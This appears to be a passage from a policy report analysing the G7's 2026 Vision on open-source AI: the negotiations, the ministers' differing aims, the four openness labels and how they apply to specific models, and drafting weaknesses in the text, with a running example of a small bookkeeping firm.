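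The exemptions have a drawback for small firms. Open source providers no longer have to document, for companies such as the bookkeeping firm's software supplier, what a model can do, where it fails and how to integrate it. The supplier might therefore get less guidance with an open model than with a closed one. But it can adapt an open model without taking on the provider's duties, unless its changes use more than about a third of the computing power of the original training. Fine-tuning on a few thousand invoices would use far less than that.

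### Cases of open washing

The best-known accusation concerns Llama 2, which Meta released on 18 July 2023 under its own licence. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for a separate licence, and nobody could use the model's output to improve other large language models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, nevertheless announced Llama 2 as open source. *The New York Times* and *The Economist* took up the accusation of open washing in 2024. OpenUK, Meta's partner at the launch, still calls it one of the most important steps in the history of AI openness, but concludes that Llama 2 "could not legitimately be described as open source". The licence would also fail the European Commission's test because of its limit on user numbers.

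These two restrictions mattered mainly to Meta's competitors. Neither would have affected a small bookkeeping firm, which will not reach 700 million users and does not plan to build a language model.

Small firms face a greater risk from a less well-known practice, in which developers take a model with a restrictive licence, fine-tune it and publish the result under Apache 2.0. White and colleagues note that the law does not allow these developers to change the original terms. A firm that trusts the new label could therefore break the first developer's licence without knowing it. White and colleagues also cite a finding that about 65% of the models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, had no licence at all. They attribute part of the problem to confusion about how licences work, so some wrong labels are honest mistakes.

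It is harder to judge a developer that uses a real open source licence, withholds the training code and calls the model open source AI. This is open washing by the OSI's definition, but a developer that never accepted the definition can say it has done nothing wrong. The question affects every leading open model. RedMonk sorted 68 important models by the G7's criteria in 2026 and found 28 closed ones, 20 with weights under an open source licence and 20 with weights under a restrictive one. None qualified as open source AI. DeepSeek arguably came closest, having published part of its training code. IBM had published detailed documentation of its training but not the code. OLMo and Pythia come with their data, code and weights, but RedMonk left them out because they could not compete with the models in the sample.

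The OSI has no trade mark on "open source", so it cannot stop anyone from misusing the term. Outside EU law, a developer who does so risks little more than criticism. Many people in the field had already started to avoid the argument. OpenUK recalls that by the Paris summit of February 2025 they were talking less about "open source AI" and more about "open models" and "AI openness".

### The OECD's case for openness

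The OECD used the broader term in *Benefits of AI openness*, its discussion paper for the G7. According to Digital Watch, the paper defined openness as the broad availability of any of the main components of AI, including weights, code, datasets, safety tools and computing resources. This let the OECD discuss benefits without deciding how much a developer must release before a model counts as open source. The paper drew on the OECD's own analysis, data from its AI policy observatory and outside research, and organised the material by an "AI stack" of layers such as infrastructure, data, models and the tools built on them.

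The paper argues that the cost of using AI depends on competition and scale. Users of a closed model pay for both the model and the computing, and MIT Sloan considers high markups almost inevitable when there are few sellers. Anyone can host an open model, but a business that runs one itself has to buy or rent a powerful machine, which costs the same whether it is busy or idle.

If the machine costs $1,000 a month and a closed model charges one cent per invoice, running the open model is cheaper only above 100,000 invoices a month, far more than twelve bookkeepers would handle. High-volume users break even quickly, according to UkrINTEI's summary of the paper. A small firm can still share in the savings by paying a hosting company for each use, because the host spreads the machine's cost over many customers.

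The OECD's 90% figure for the performance of open models at launch is an average, so a firm cannot use it to judge whether a model is good enough for its own work. It also goes out of date quickly. OpenUK reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came fourth in Artificial Analysis's intelligence ranking in July 2026, close behind the best closed models.

The estimate for economic output is less useful because it is weak evidence of adoption. The link between growth and open source AI activity is statistically significant, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the activity measure, contributions to GitHub, shows where programmers write AI software, not where businesses use it. A country whose small firms all ran foreign open models would score poorly if few of its programmers contributed code.

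The paper also presents openness as a way to depend less on foreign suppliers. This is true of a model that firms and governments have already downloaded, but they still depend on its developer for a better one, which the developer may decide to keep closed. Alibaba published the weights of earlier Qwen models but offered the Qwen 3.7 generation only through its own cloud service, and OpenUK notes that the models from Meta's new AI division have so far been closed.

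Most of the benefits for users that the OECD describes, such as lower prices, local control and adaptation to a particular trade, require only public weights and a licence that permits business use. The paper's evidence on cost and performance does not show that access to training code and data makes AI cheaper or better for a small firm. The OECD's findings on adoption therefore support wider access to weights more than they support the OSI's stricter definition.

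## January to May 2026: the negotiations, the session on adoption and the ministers' positions

France took over the G7 presidency on 1 January 2026 and had five months to get seven governments to agree on what makes an AI system open source, which developers had argued about for years. Roland Lescure, the economy minister, presented France's plans in Paris on 3 February. Two of these plans concerned adoption, according to the French Economy Ministry's *Présidence française du G7* (2026), the document for that press conference. France hoped that a common approach to defining open-source AI would allow companies, especially small ones, to use AI more widely. It was also developing an online platform with the French labour ministry where small firms could assess their own digital and AI skills.

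Both plans had changed by May. The French government's *Présidence française du G7* (2026), the press kit for the ministers' meeting, describes the aim of the plan on openness as common terms for different degrees of openness and the conditions attached to them. Governments could probably agree on this more easily than on a single test, because a government that found a strict definition unrealistic could still accept it as the highest level on a scale. The platform had become a tool that would also show firms what they could gain from AI, using an OECD method. The labour ministry's early involvement in the platform may explain why the ministers later promised to offer the tool on a training website that is part of the G7's work on employment.

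### Twelve days of talks

Officials from the digital ministries negotiated for twelve days in all, spread over three months.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | France presents its priorities | Paris |
| 24–25 February | First working meeting | Online |
| 24–25 March | Second working meeting | Paris |
| 15 April | Interim session | Online |
| 22–23 April | Third working meeting | Paris |
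| 12–13 May | Interim session | Online |
| 20 May | Interim session | Online |
| 26–27 May | Fourth working meeting | Paris |
| 28 May | Industry summit (TECH7) | Paris |
| 29 May | Ministers meet and adopt the declaration | Paris |

The hardest subject was the environment. On 27 May, the last day of the fourth working meeting, French officials briefed reporters on what the Americans would not accept. Herrero (2026) writes in *US refuses to budge on environmental impact of tech* that the United States would not commit to tackling the sector's environmental impact or discuss regulating "industry players". The French finance ministry told reporters that even the heading "environmental impact of digital technology" had been a "red line" for the Americans, according to AFP's *Digital G7 discusses online child protection* (2026). France changed the heading to "supporting the resilience and performance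 of the digital sector". The timetable in the press kit still lists a session on "resilience and sustainability", so either the change came late or not everyone noticed it.

Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for AI and digital affairs, chaired the digital track and made modest claims for the outcome. Dawn's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026) quotes her as saying that the Americans now recognised that the issue "needs to be discussed", which they had not done at the start.

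Reporters heard of no comparable dispute about adoption. The Vision's labels are voluntary and the questionnaire imposes no obligations, so a government that refused to discuss regulating companies could agree to both. The American position also limited what the other delegations could ask for. Requiring developers to label their models correctly, for instance, would have meant regulating companies.

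### The OSI as drafting partner

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a small non-profit, worked on the Vision for three months, almost the whole negotiation. Its staff commented on drafts and joined the talks, online and in Paris. The French press kit lists the OSI's executive director, Duane O'Brien, under "associated organisations" alongside Yasushi Masaki, deputy secretary-general of the OECD, an organisation of governments.

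The Open Source Initiative calls itself a "knowledge partner" in the process. It had spent years drafting its own definition of open source AI and collecting objections, so it could tell negotiators which wordings had already failed. O'Brien said that governments and representatives of the open source community had never worked together so directly on a document of this kind.

The OSI was helping to settle a dispute in which it had its own definition to defend against rivals who wanted a looser one. The ministers also thanked "other members of the community" but did not name any, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone in the talks argued against the OSI. However, the governments did change the OSI's text, tightening its rule on training data and giving models released with weights but no training code an approved label of their own.

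After the ministers adopted the declaration, O'Brien told them that open source had transformed the software industry because developers shared an understanding of what the term meant. This is only partly true, since Linux and the Apache web server were already widely used before anyone coined the term in 1998. The agreed definition probably mattered more to buyers than to programmers, because a company whose lawyers have approved a standard licence once does not need to review it again for the next product. The ministers wanted the same benefit for AI.

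### What the technology industry asked for

The industry presented its views on 28 May at the summit of TECH7, an alliance of nine technology trade associations from the G7 countries and the EU, formed during Britain's 2021 G7 presidency. Its members include techUK, Bitkom in Germany and ITI in the United States. *techUK joins TECH7 Summit in Paris to launch joint statement* (Breare, 2026) reports that ministers from every G7 country except Britain and Japan attended. A panel on spreading AI through the economy included speakers from Salesforce and Sage. Sage sells accounting software to small businesses, so a bookkeeping firm is quite likely to encounter AI through such a company.

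In its joint declaration, TECH7 (2026) named four obstacles to adoption: a shortage of skills, poor access to good data, rules that differ between countries, and small firms' limited access to computing power. It welcomed Canada's Blueprint of 2025 and asked governments to carry it out urgently. For small firms, it wanted incentives, vouchers, shared computing and public purchasing that would create demand for AI products. It also wanted the members' earlier promises turned into funded plans with deadlines and someone responsible for them.

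The associations asked governments to estimate the burden on micro firms and the self-employed before making new rules for AI or online platforms. They also proposed a "Digital Business Passport", under which a company that had shown it complied with the rules in one G7 country would have this recognised in the others. Some of these measures would help small firms, but the associations' large members would gain at least as much from having fewer sets of rules to follow.

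TECH7 wrote little about open source. It asked governments to support open and collaborative AI, including open source AI, and to adapt regulation to how open projects work. It did not ask for a definition or labels, although the governments had been negotiating both since February. Trade associations that represent both sellers of closed models and publishers of open ones would have found it hard to agree on who deserves which label.

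Bitkom says the associations handed their declaration to the ministers ahead of the meeting. By then the officials had finished their last round of talks, so it could hardly have changed the ministers' text. The adopted measure closest to what TECH7 wanted is a practical tool to help small firms assess gaps in their skills, which France had already announced in February. Breare was glad to see many of TECH7's priorities reflected in the ministers' declaration. It does cover many of the same subjects, but it doesn't include the vouchers or the funded plans.

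### Seventy minutes on adoption

The ministers met at the French economy ministry in Bercy. They had breakfast with guests from Brazil, India, Kenya, South Korea and Switzerland, then spent 70 minutes on safe AI. The session on adoption was scheduled for 11:10 to 12:20. If the seven countries and the EU shared the time equally, each had less than nine minutes to cover both open source and small firms, without counting time for the OECD or other speakers. The timetable allowed ten minutes at the end of the afternoon for adopting the declaration. Officials had already finished their talks, so the ministers were probably stating positions that morning rather than bargaining. The main record of what they said is the delegations' own accounts, which seldom make clear which session a remark comes from.

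It is not certain who chaired the session. Key4biz's *L'Italia alla ministeriale ICT del G7*, an Italian news report, states that Adolfo Urso, Italy's minister for enterprises, presided over it "for Italy", and that Alessio Butti, the under-secretary for innovation, presided over the session on safe AI. The French agenda names no chair for any session. Three Japanese ministries each sent a delegate, and none of their accounts of the day mentions an Italian chair. Teleborsa's *G7, Urso porta a Parigi modello italiano su IA e data center* reports only that Urso spoke at the opening of the meeting.

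Most likely each of the two men led the Italian delegation in one session. France was chairing the meeting, so nobody needed to preside "for Italy", and it would have been odd for France to give both of the morning's sessions to the same country. But a host can ask a colleague to moderate a discussion, and none of these accounts rules that out.

### Sovereignty in Paris, Rome, Berlin and Brussels

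Nine days earlier, on 20 May, while officials were holding their last online session, Le Hénanff testified under oath to a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence. In the official record, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 46* (2026), she calls digital sovereignty the common thread of her work as minister. To be sovereign, in her view, a country has to know what it depends on, develop French and European alternatives, and enforce its own rules. She also said that the relationship with the United States had deteriorated and that Europeans could no longer take it for granted.

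She therefore wanted a "European preference" in strategic fields such as AI and cloud computing. Since a summit in Berlin in November 2025, France and Germany had been working on criteria for it, including where a supplier has its head office, where it stores data and where the staff who run the service are based. David Amiel, the minister for public accounts, told the same hearing that American companies receive 80% of what European businesses and administrations spend on cloud services and software.

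Le Hénanff linked this directly to the G7's work on openness. Four days after the Paris meeting, during a question to the government recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *G7 numérique*, she said the shared vision of open source would help to "democratise" AI and make France more sovereign. The reasoning in the French press kit is that open source could let start-ups, researchers and public bodies innovate at lower cost without depending on the suppliers of closed models.

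Urso defined sovereignty more loosely. He said in Paris that it meant involving others, not excluding them, to strengthen "our ability to choose". He quoted Pope Leo XIV's new encyclical on AI to argue for keeping people at the centre of technology. Most of his other reported remarks were about data centres, including one that Italy was building in a disused mine in Trentino. He discussed adoption mainly in a separate meeting with Le Hénanff, where he described Italian programmes to support investment in AI and its spread among firms. The two also agreed to promote European solutions and reduce strategic dependence in critical services, so Urso's policy was closer to hers than his definition suggests.

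Butti made the fullest argument about small firms. He told reporters that open models and open source AI could lower the barriers to entry, help small and medium-sized firms, and prevent new dependence on a few large global companies. But he said openness also required governance, meaning "clear rules, solid definitions, responsibility". He wanted an approach in line with the EU's AI Act, with stricter treatment of riskier uses. Of all the ministers' remarks, Butti's come closest to the logic of the Vision, because he treated a definition as a condition for small firms to benefit.

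Deutschlandfunk (2026) reports a remark by Karsten Wildberger, the German digital minister, that the preliminary talks had been very good, but nothing he said in Paris about AI adoption, small firms or open source is on record. His earlier statements give some idea of his position. At the Berlin summit in November 2025, he said that having a real choice was the core of digital sovereignty, that Europe had been a mere customer and spectator for too long, and that regulation was too complicated, as heise online's *European Digital Summit* reports. Earlier in 2025, soon after he left the electronics retailer Ceconomy for the government, he had called for more innovation-friendly rules on AI and data protection and for a "German stack", meaning the set of layers, from infrastructure to applications, that a digital service runs on, according to heise online's *New Digital Minister*. He and Urso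 thus both saw sovereignty as having a choice, but Wildberger put more weight on removing rules.

Henna Virkkunen, who is responsible for technological sovereignty at the European Commission, represented it at the meeting. No statement she made there is on record. The closest available is *第4回日EUデジタルパートナーシップ閣僚級会合における共同声明* (2026), a joint statement by Japan and the EU from a meeting she co-chaired in Brussels on 5 May. The two sides agreed that digital transformation works better with partners than alone, and promised to build resilient supply chains based on shared values. The wording is diplomatic, and Japan also had to accept it. The Commission was blunter in a package of proposals on 3 June, which included a commitment to open source to reduce dependence on mostly American technology giants, according to Tech Policy Press' *G7 summit set to kick off amidst allies widening rift*.

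### Growth, trust and fewer rules

Japan's delegates argued for openness without mentioning dependence. Takuo Komori, the parliamentary vice-minister for the economy, stressed that open models help developers build new models and services faster and help industry adopt them, according to METI's *Parliamentary Vice-Minister Komori Visits the French Republic* (2026). He called the spread of AI among small firms essential to the growth of the whole Japanese economy. That year, his ministry had strengthened its hands-on support for small firms' productivity, including help with adopting AI. Unlike a five-minute questionnaire, an adviser who works with a firm over time can respond to its particular problems.

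The other two Japanese delegates raised different concerns. Taiichiro Tomiyasu, who presented Japan's guideline on buying generative AI, told the meeting that safe AI depends on access to diverse data, and so on data flowing across borders. Japan's Digital Agency presents this as a concern in all four parts of the declaration. Noriko Horiuchi, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, wanted more small firms to join the Hiroshima AI Process reporting scheme, a voluntary G7 scheme in which organisations describe how they apply a code of conduct for advanced AI. According to the ministry's *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026), she hoped a revised reporting form would attract them. Hers is one of the few remarks that treat small firms as having something to report about AI, not only as customers for it.

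Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, said in the Department for Science, Innovation &amp; Technology's announcement that citizens and businesses would benefit from AI only if they trusted companies to develop it safely and responsibly. She counted "backing our small businesses to adopt AI" among the meeting's results but did not mention open source or sovereignty. British non-users in the OECD's survey most often said that AI did not suit their work, though lack of trust is also a plausible obstacle to adoption.

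Digital Watch's *Canada pushes digital innovation agenda at G7 Digital Ministers' Meeting* (2026) summarises the programme of Canada's Evan Solomon without quoting him. The programme consisted of closer cooperation on AI and quantum research, a joint statement with France on quantum science, and new projects that apply AI to medical diagnosis and surgery. The discussions he attended also dealt with bringing public policy and industry together to speed up adoption. The summary contains nothing specific about small firms or open models, although Canada had written the Blueprint.

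Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, led the American delegation. His remarks in the Paris sessions are not on record, so this account of his position relies on his earlier speeches and on what French officials said about the negotiations. He had opened the G7 ministers' meeting in Montreal in December 2025 by urging governments to remove regulatory obstacles to adoption. Fox News quotes him as wanting to avoid "weighing down innovators with undue regulatory burdens", though he added that complete deregulation would not bring the full benefits of AI. In February 2026 he used the Europeans' own vocabulary when he encouraged countries to pursue strategic autonomy and deploy AI quickly, according to Peace Corps Connect's *No Euro tone again* (2026), a reposted news item. If its headline about a "sovereign" American stack is fair, he was inviting other countries to become independent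 by buying American technology.

Europeans disagreed about rules among themselves as well as with the United States. The French press kit says that the EU's binding AI Act should have influence beyond Europe, so that nobody gains an advantage from looser rules elsewhere. But at the inquiry on 20 May, Le Hénanff welcomed an EU agreement to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk systems, a delay that French and European technology companies had hoped for. Wildberger's earlier complaints about regulation also seem close to Kratsios's views. Butti was the firmest defender of the Act among those whose views are known.

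### Open or European?

All the delegates who spoke about small firms wanted them to use more AI, and nobody is on record as opposing open models. They differed on why openness mattered. Komori valued it because more developers and companies could use the technology, regardless of who had made it. Le Hénanff and Butti also saw it as a way to escape dependence on a few suppliers, which in cloud services and software are mostly American.

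Openness serves that second purpose only up to a point. Suppose the bookkeeping firm's software supplier has to choose between a Chinese model with public weights and an open source licence, and a closed model from a French company. The Chinese model would let the supplier change hosts, while the French one would tie it to a single seller. But the French model would do better on the criteria Le Hénanff described to the inquiry, which concern a supplier's head office, data storage and staff. The Vision cannot settle this choice, because its labels depend on what a developer releases and under which licence, not on where the developer is based. Suppliers could realistically face such a choice, since the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have published some of the most capable open models.

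Hosting is a further problem, because in Europe the hosting company is often American. A small firm can change models freely and still pay the same cloud provider and send it clients' invoices. A common vocabulary for models will not reduce this dependence, but building data centres in France could, and Le Hénanff told parliament that France intended to do so.

The American delegation could easily support wider use of AI, because American companies sell so much of it, but it would have had little reason to sign a text about buying less from them. In the declaration's preamble, the G7 ministers wrote that they wanted to "strengthen national competitiveness". A French minister could take that phrase to mean European suppliers, and an American minister could take it to mean exports.

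## The four degrees of openness in the G7 Vision

The seven governments had different aims for openness but agreed on terms to describe it. Their Vision consists of an introduction, four principles, a scale with four labels and a glossary. The G7 ministers address it first to governments, model developers, foundations and open source communities. They say it "may also serve as a reference" for a second group, which includes small firms.

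### The principles

The first principle is that communities of developers, researchers and companies have shaped what openness means, and the ministers encourage governments to keep working with them. The second is that openness lies on a spectrum, so people should say how open a model is instead of calling it "open". This clearly departs from the OSI's yes-or-no definition, even though the OSI helped to write the Vision.

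Under the third principle, five elements determine how open a model is: the restrictions on its use, the weights, the deployment code, the training code and the training data. The ministers write that each extra component adds to the potential for innovation, reproducibility and resilience.

The fourth principle is that anyone who calls an AI "open" should at least state which components are available and whether restrictions apply. A developer could do this without the G7's labels, for example by writing "weights and deployment code, free for any use except resale as a cloud service". The bookkeeping firm's software supplier would learn more from that description than from a label.

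### The labels

| Label | Weights | Deployment code | Training code | Training data | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Yes | Yes | Yes | All | Open source |
| Open Source AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | All, except data that are legally or technically impossible to share, which the developer must describe | Open source |
| Open Weights AI | Yes | Yes | Not required | Not required | Open source |
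| Weights Available AI | Yes | Yes | Not required | Not required | Restricts use, for example by purpose, by country or to non-commercial use |

All four labels also require the developer to release the AI free of charge.

A restrictive licence puts a model at the bottom of the scale however much its developer releases. A laboratory that published all its code and data but banned commercial use would get the same label, Weights Available AI, as a company that published only the weights and the code to run them.

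Releasing part of a component does not count either. DeepSeek released some of its training code, including code for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, but RedMonk did not consider this enough to count any of DeepSeek's models as Open Source AI.

### What counts as an open source licence

The glossary defines an open source licence as one that permits "use, inspection, modification, and redistribution without restrictions". Taken literally, this would exclude almost every licence. Even the MIT licence, one of the most permissive, requires people to keep the copyright notice, and the GNU General Public License requires anyone who passes on a modified program to use the same licence. The ministers must have meant to include both, since they refer readers to the licence lists of the OSI and the GNU Project. Readers need to use the GNU list with some care, because it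 also includes licences that the project rejects.

Data are harder to fit into this definition. Open Source AI with Open Data has to include the full training data under an open source licence. The OSI's list consists of software licences, but developers usually release datasets under data licences such as ODC-BY. Developers also cannot license the text they collect from web pages, because other people own the copyright. On a strict reading, no model trained on the open web would qualify for the top label. It makes more sense to accept any dataset that everyone can download and use, as the classifications below do.

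### The rule on training data

A developer that wants the label Open Source AI must release all its training data unless sharing is "legally or technically impossible". It must provide Training Data Information for any data it withholds. The glossary entry for this term closely follows the OSI's definition of Data Information and has the same three parts: a complete description of the training data, a list of the publicly available data, and a list of the data that others can get from third parties.

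The G7 changed when a developer may rely on such a description. Its definition includes the duty to share data, which the OSI had left to a separate FAQ.

Patient records can stay private under both the G7 Vision and the OSI's definition. But a company that had spent two years cleaning up a collection of out-of-copyright books would fail the G7's test if it kept the collection from competitors. Under the OSI's definition, it could argue that describing the collection was enough.

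The G7 also relaxed one requirement of the Open Source Initiative's definition. The OSI points out that the Vision requires data information only where the data themselves are missing, while the OSI's definition always requires it. A developer could therefore earn the top label by releasing trillions of words of text without describing them. Researchers would have to study the training code, which in the G7's definition includes the code that processes and filters data, to work out how the developer had chosen the text.

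### How to place a model

The ministers do not explain how to apply the labels, but their definitions imply the following steps:

1. Can anyone download the weights free of charge? If not, the model gets no label.
2. Has the developer released the code needed to run the model or to make it work with standard software? If not, the model gets no label.
3. Does the licence restrict who may use the model, where, or for what? If so, the model is Weights Available AI. A licence on the OSI's list passes, and any other needs a full reading.
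4. Has the developer released the complete training code, including filters and settings, under an open source licence? If not, the model is Open Weights AI.
5. Has the developer released all the training data? If so, the model is Open Source AI with Open Data.
6. Is it impossible to share the missing data, and has the developer described them as the glossary requires? If both are true, the model is Open Source AI. Otherwise it is Open Weights AI.

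The owner of a small firm could complete the first three steps in about an hour, and those steps determine whether the firm may use the model. Checking the training code and data requires a specialist.

### Six models of late 2026

| Model | Licence | Released beyond the weights and deployment code | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (Ai2) | Apache 2.0 | Training code and data | Open Source AI with Open Data |
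| K2 Horizon, largest version (MBZUAI) | Apache 2.0 | Training code and data promised | Open Weights AI until they are public |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | MIT | No complete training code | Open Weights AI |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | Apache 2.0 | Nothing | Open Weights AI |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Modified MIT | Makes no difference to the label | Weights Available AI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | Moonshot's own | Makes no difference to the label | Weights Available AI |

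The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, released the Olmo 3 family of models in November 2025. According to The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model*, Ai2 opened every training step and dataset for inspection, including Dolma 3, a collection of six trillion tokens (words or parts of words). A member of the Olmo team writes in Interconnects' *Olmo 3* that the training code and logs are also available. Ai2 has since released Olmo Hybrid, a smaller model that it also calls fully open, and in October 2026 it published new code for training much larger models.

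K2 Horizon shows that a model's label can change as more of its parts are released. On 3 September 2026 MBZUAI (2026), a university in Abu Dhabi, announced six models, each "released fully open" with its code and training data. But the university's Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) writes on the page for the largest, *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, that the data and the training code "will be released", so the model is Open Weights AI until they are.

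The smaller versions were further along, and IFM's *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF* describes saved weights from earlier stages of training as already public. Where IFM cannot redistribute data, it discloses how it built and mixed the data. The smaller versions therefore probably belong under Open Source AI, one step below Olmo 3.

DeepSeek V4 Pro has the MIT licence, according to Alibaba Cloud's list of model licences, so anyone may use, change or sell it. Muse Glimmer, Meta's group of models designed to run on a laptop (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*), has the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Amanda Brock, OpenUK's chief executive, calls this "a true open source licence" and a marked change from Llama, but notes that Meta released only the weights (Saini, 2026, *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*). Muse Glimmer may be the most useful model in the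 table for the bookkeeping firm, which wants to keep clients' invoices in the office.

Mistral Medium 3.5, from the French company Mistral, has a "modified MIT licence" with an exception based on revenue, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026). A buyer could easily overlook the exception and rate the model one degree too open.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

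Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November 2026. Its licence lets people use, modify and redistribute the model with two conditions, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. A company that offers the model to others as a service and earns more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name.

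The first condition is a commercial restriction, so the model is Weights Available AI. Moonshot's licences used to be looser. Its K2 model of July 2025 had an MIT licence with one addition, the rule about displaying the name (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026). ScanCode LicenseDB, a database of software licences, classifies those terms as "Permissive" in its entry *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*. It is debatable whether such a rule restricts use in the G7's sense.

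The licence for Kimi K3, the direct predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has the same two conditions and spells out how they work. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, the conditions do not apply to a company's internal use, and merely building the model into a product's features does not count as offering the model as a service. If K3.1 Pro has the same exemptions, the bookkeeping firm could use it freely, and its software supplier could build it into an invoicing program.

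In practice, the restriction would still affect them. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, and even a heavily compressed copy is about 1.4 terabytes, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重*, a Chinese news report. Neither the firm nor a small supplier is likely to own a machine that can run it, so they would have to rent it from a hosting company. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the $20 million threshold for K3 "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Most hosts therefore need an agreement with Moonshot, which can affect their prices.

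A buyer cannot learn any of this from the label Weights Available AI. The same label would apply to a model that the bookkeeping firm could not use at all because the licence banned all business use.

### RedMonk's count

Of the 40 models in RedMonk's sample that were not closed, 20 fell under each of the two lower labels and none under Open Source AI. RedMonk had assembled most of the sample two weeks before the Paris meeting to compare open and closed models on standard tests. RedMonk's *Open and Closed* (2026) found that closed models led but open ones were catching up faster over time. An open model took 18 months to match GPT-4 on a test of general knowledge, but only three months to match Claude Opus 4.6 on graduate-level science questions. Of the 42 American models in that survey, 64% were closed, while all 17 Chinese models had public weights.

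The survey also found that models with restrictive licences performed no better than models with open source licences, so in May 2026 a firm could insist on an open source licence without giving up quality. By November the choice had become harder because Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has a restrictive licence, ranked first among models with public weights on Agent Arena, IT之家 reports. Agent Arena rates models on real users' tasks.

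RedMonk was less likely to find any Open Source AI because it excluded Olmo and Pythia, but other evidence suggests that a different sample would have given a similar result. Mozilla examined 16 notable releases for a report in September 2026 and found none with the complete data recipe that the OSI's definition requires, according to Tech.eu. Half of the ten most used models in a Mozilla report had OSI-approved licences, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. RedMonk found the same proportion in its sample.

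### Has "open weights" become the working term?

RedMonk concluded that the G7 had defined open source AI and made the term irrelevant at the same time. If no leading model meets the definition, developers need another name for their models, and "open weights" is the obvious one. RedMonk welcomed this because companies could benefit from the good reputation of "open" without stretching the meaning of "open source", which could go back to describing code.

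The term "open-weight" is popular. Moonshot applies it to K3.1 Pro, Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* uses it throughout, and MBZUAI complained in September that talk of "open weights" had dominated the headlines for weeks. The Vision probably did little to popularize the term, since The Decoder was already writing in 2025 that most so-called open source models were really "open weights" models.

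Many people also still use "open-weight" and "open-source" interchangeably, as the OSI observed in its article. Nolan's report on Muse Glimmer, for example, uses the first term for the models in its headline and the second in its opening sentence.

The G7's definition of "open weights" has not been widely adopted. Under the Vision, Open Weights AI must have an open source licence, which Kimi K3.1 Pro does not. RedMonk's survey in May used "open weight" for models with restrictive licences, such as Llama, and "fully open" for those with open source licences. MBZUAI uses "fully open" for models that come with their training code and data. In December 2026, buyers therefore still cannot tell from the term "open-weight" whether a model's licence restricts business use, which the G7's distinction was meant to make clear.

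RedMonk added that its conclusion would hold only until truly open source models became more competitive, and K2 Horizon has narrowed the gap. In IFM's comparison, the largest version of K2 Horizon scored 1,441 on a test of professional tasks, between two models with public weights, MiniMax-M3 (1,380) and GLM 5.2 (1,498). It scored 8.6% on hard physics problems, far below GLM 5.2's 20.9%. K2 Horizon is good enough for a business to consider, and it could qualify as Open Source AI once IFM publishes the promised code and data.

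### Other reactions

The Vision attracted little public comment. The Open Source Initiative posted its announcement on its discussion forum, where nobody had replied by 13 June. Tim Chambers was one of the few people to respond elsewhere. He approved of the clear criteria and called getting the definition right "super important" (Chambers, 2026, *Open Source when it comes to AI needs to meet something*). But RedMonk doubted that the G7 could get the industry to adopt the labels and asked whether governments or industry bodies should define such terms at all.

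Neither the Free Software Foundation, which sponsors the GNU Project and its licence list, nor the large model developers appear to have responded. The developers' licences are therefore the best guide to their attitude. Two months after the ministers met, Moonshot replaced its modified MIT licence with a stricter one of its own, the "Kimi K3 License". This took its models further from open source, but the new name is less misleading because nobody will mistake it for a standard licence.

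### Weak points in the text

Nobody checks the labels that developers give their own models, and there is no register or complaints procedure. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* calls Moonshot's Kimi K3 open source, although the model's licence restricts commercial use. Moonshot had not yet released the weights when the city published that headline.

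The exception for data that are "legally or technically impossible" to share is also vague, because the ministers do not define either kind of impossibility. Ai2 published six trillion tokens, so a developer of a text model could hardly claim that size made sharing impossible. A developer of a video model might be able to, but the ministers do not say whether high storage costs would count as technical impossibility.

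The legal half of the exception could cover far more data, since developers are often allowed to train on text that they are not allowed to republish. If a contract counts as a legal obstacle, a developer could also keep its data secret by buying articles from a publisher on terms that forbid sharing them. It would still have to publish the training code and a complete description of the data, which few commercial developers have been willing to do.

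The most awkward drafting slip is in the glossary's definition of this description, which says Training Data Information "must should include" the three parts. Negotiators probably meant to replace one verb with the other and forgot to delete the original. An incomplete description disqualifies a model if the word is "must", but if it is "should", a developer could leave something out and still claim the label.

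The G7 Vision also has smaller slips. The definition of Open Source AI refers readers to "Data Information" in the glossary, but the entry is called "Training Data Information". The definition requires information only about the missing data, while the glossary entry requires a description of all the data. The second principle places models that "share only weights" at one end of the spectrum, yet even the lowest label requires deployment code. The list of five elements is missing from the third principle in the copy of the G7 text on the University of Toronto's website.

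Companies have adopted open models quickly without an agreed vocabulary, which casts doubt on the ministers' claim that unclear language undermines the benefits of openness. Tech.eu reports that models with public weights grew from almost nothing to about a third of usage by late 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Price seems to have mattered more than terminology, since Mint attributes companies' interest in Chinese models mostly to their low cost.

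Among developers who use open models, 51% get them into everyday use in a real product, compared with 63% of those who use closed models. Mozilla attributes most of the difference to a shortage of operating tools and a lack of trust. This gives the ministers some support, since clearer labels might help with trust, but labels would not provide the tools.

### The security objection

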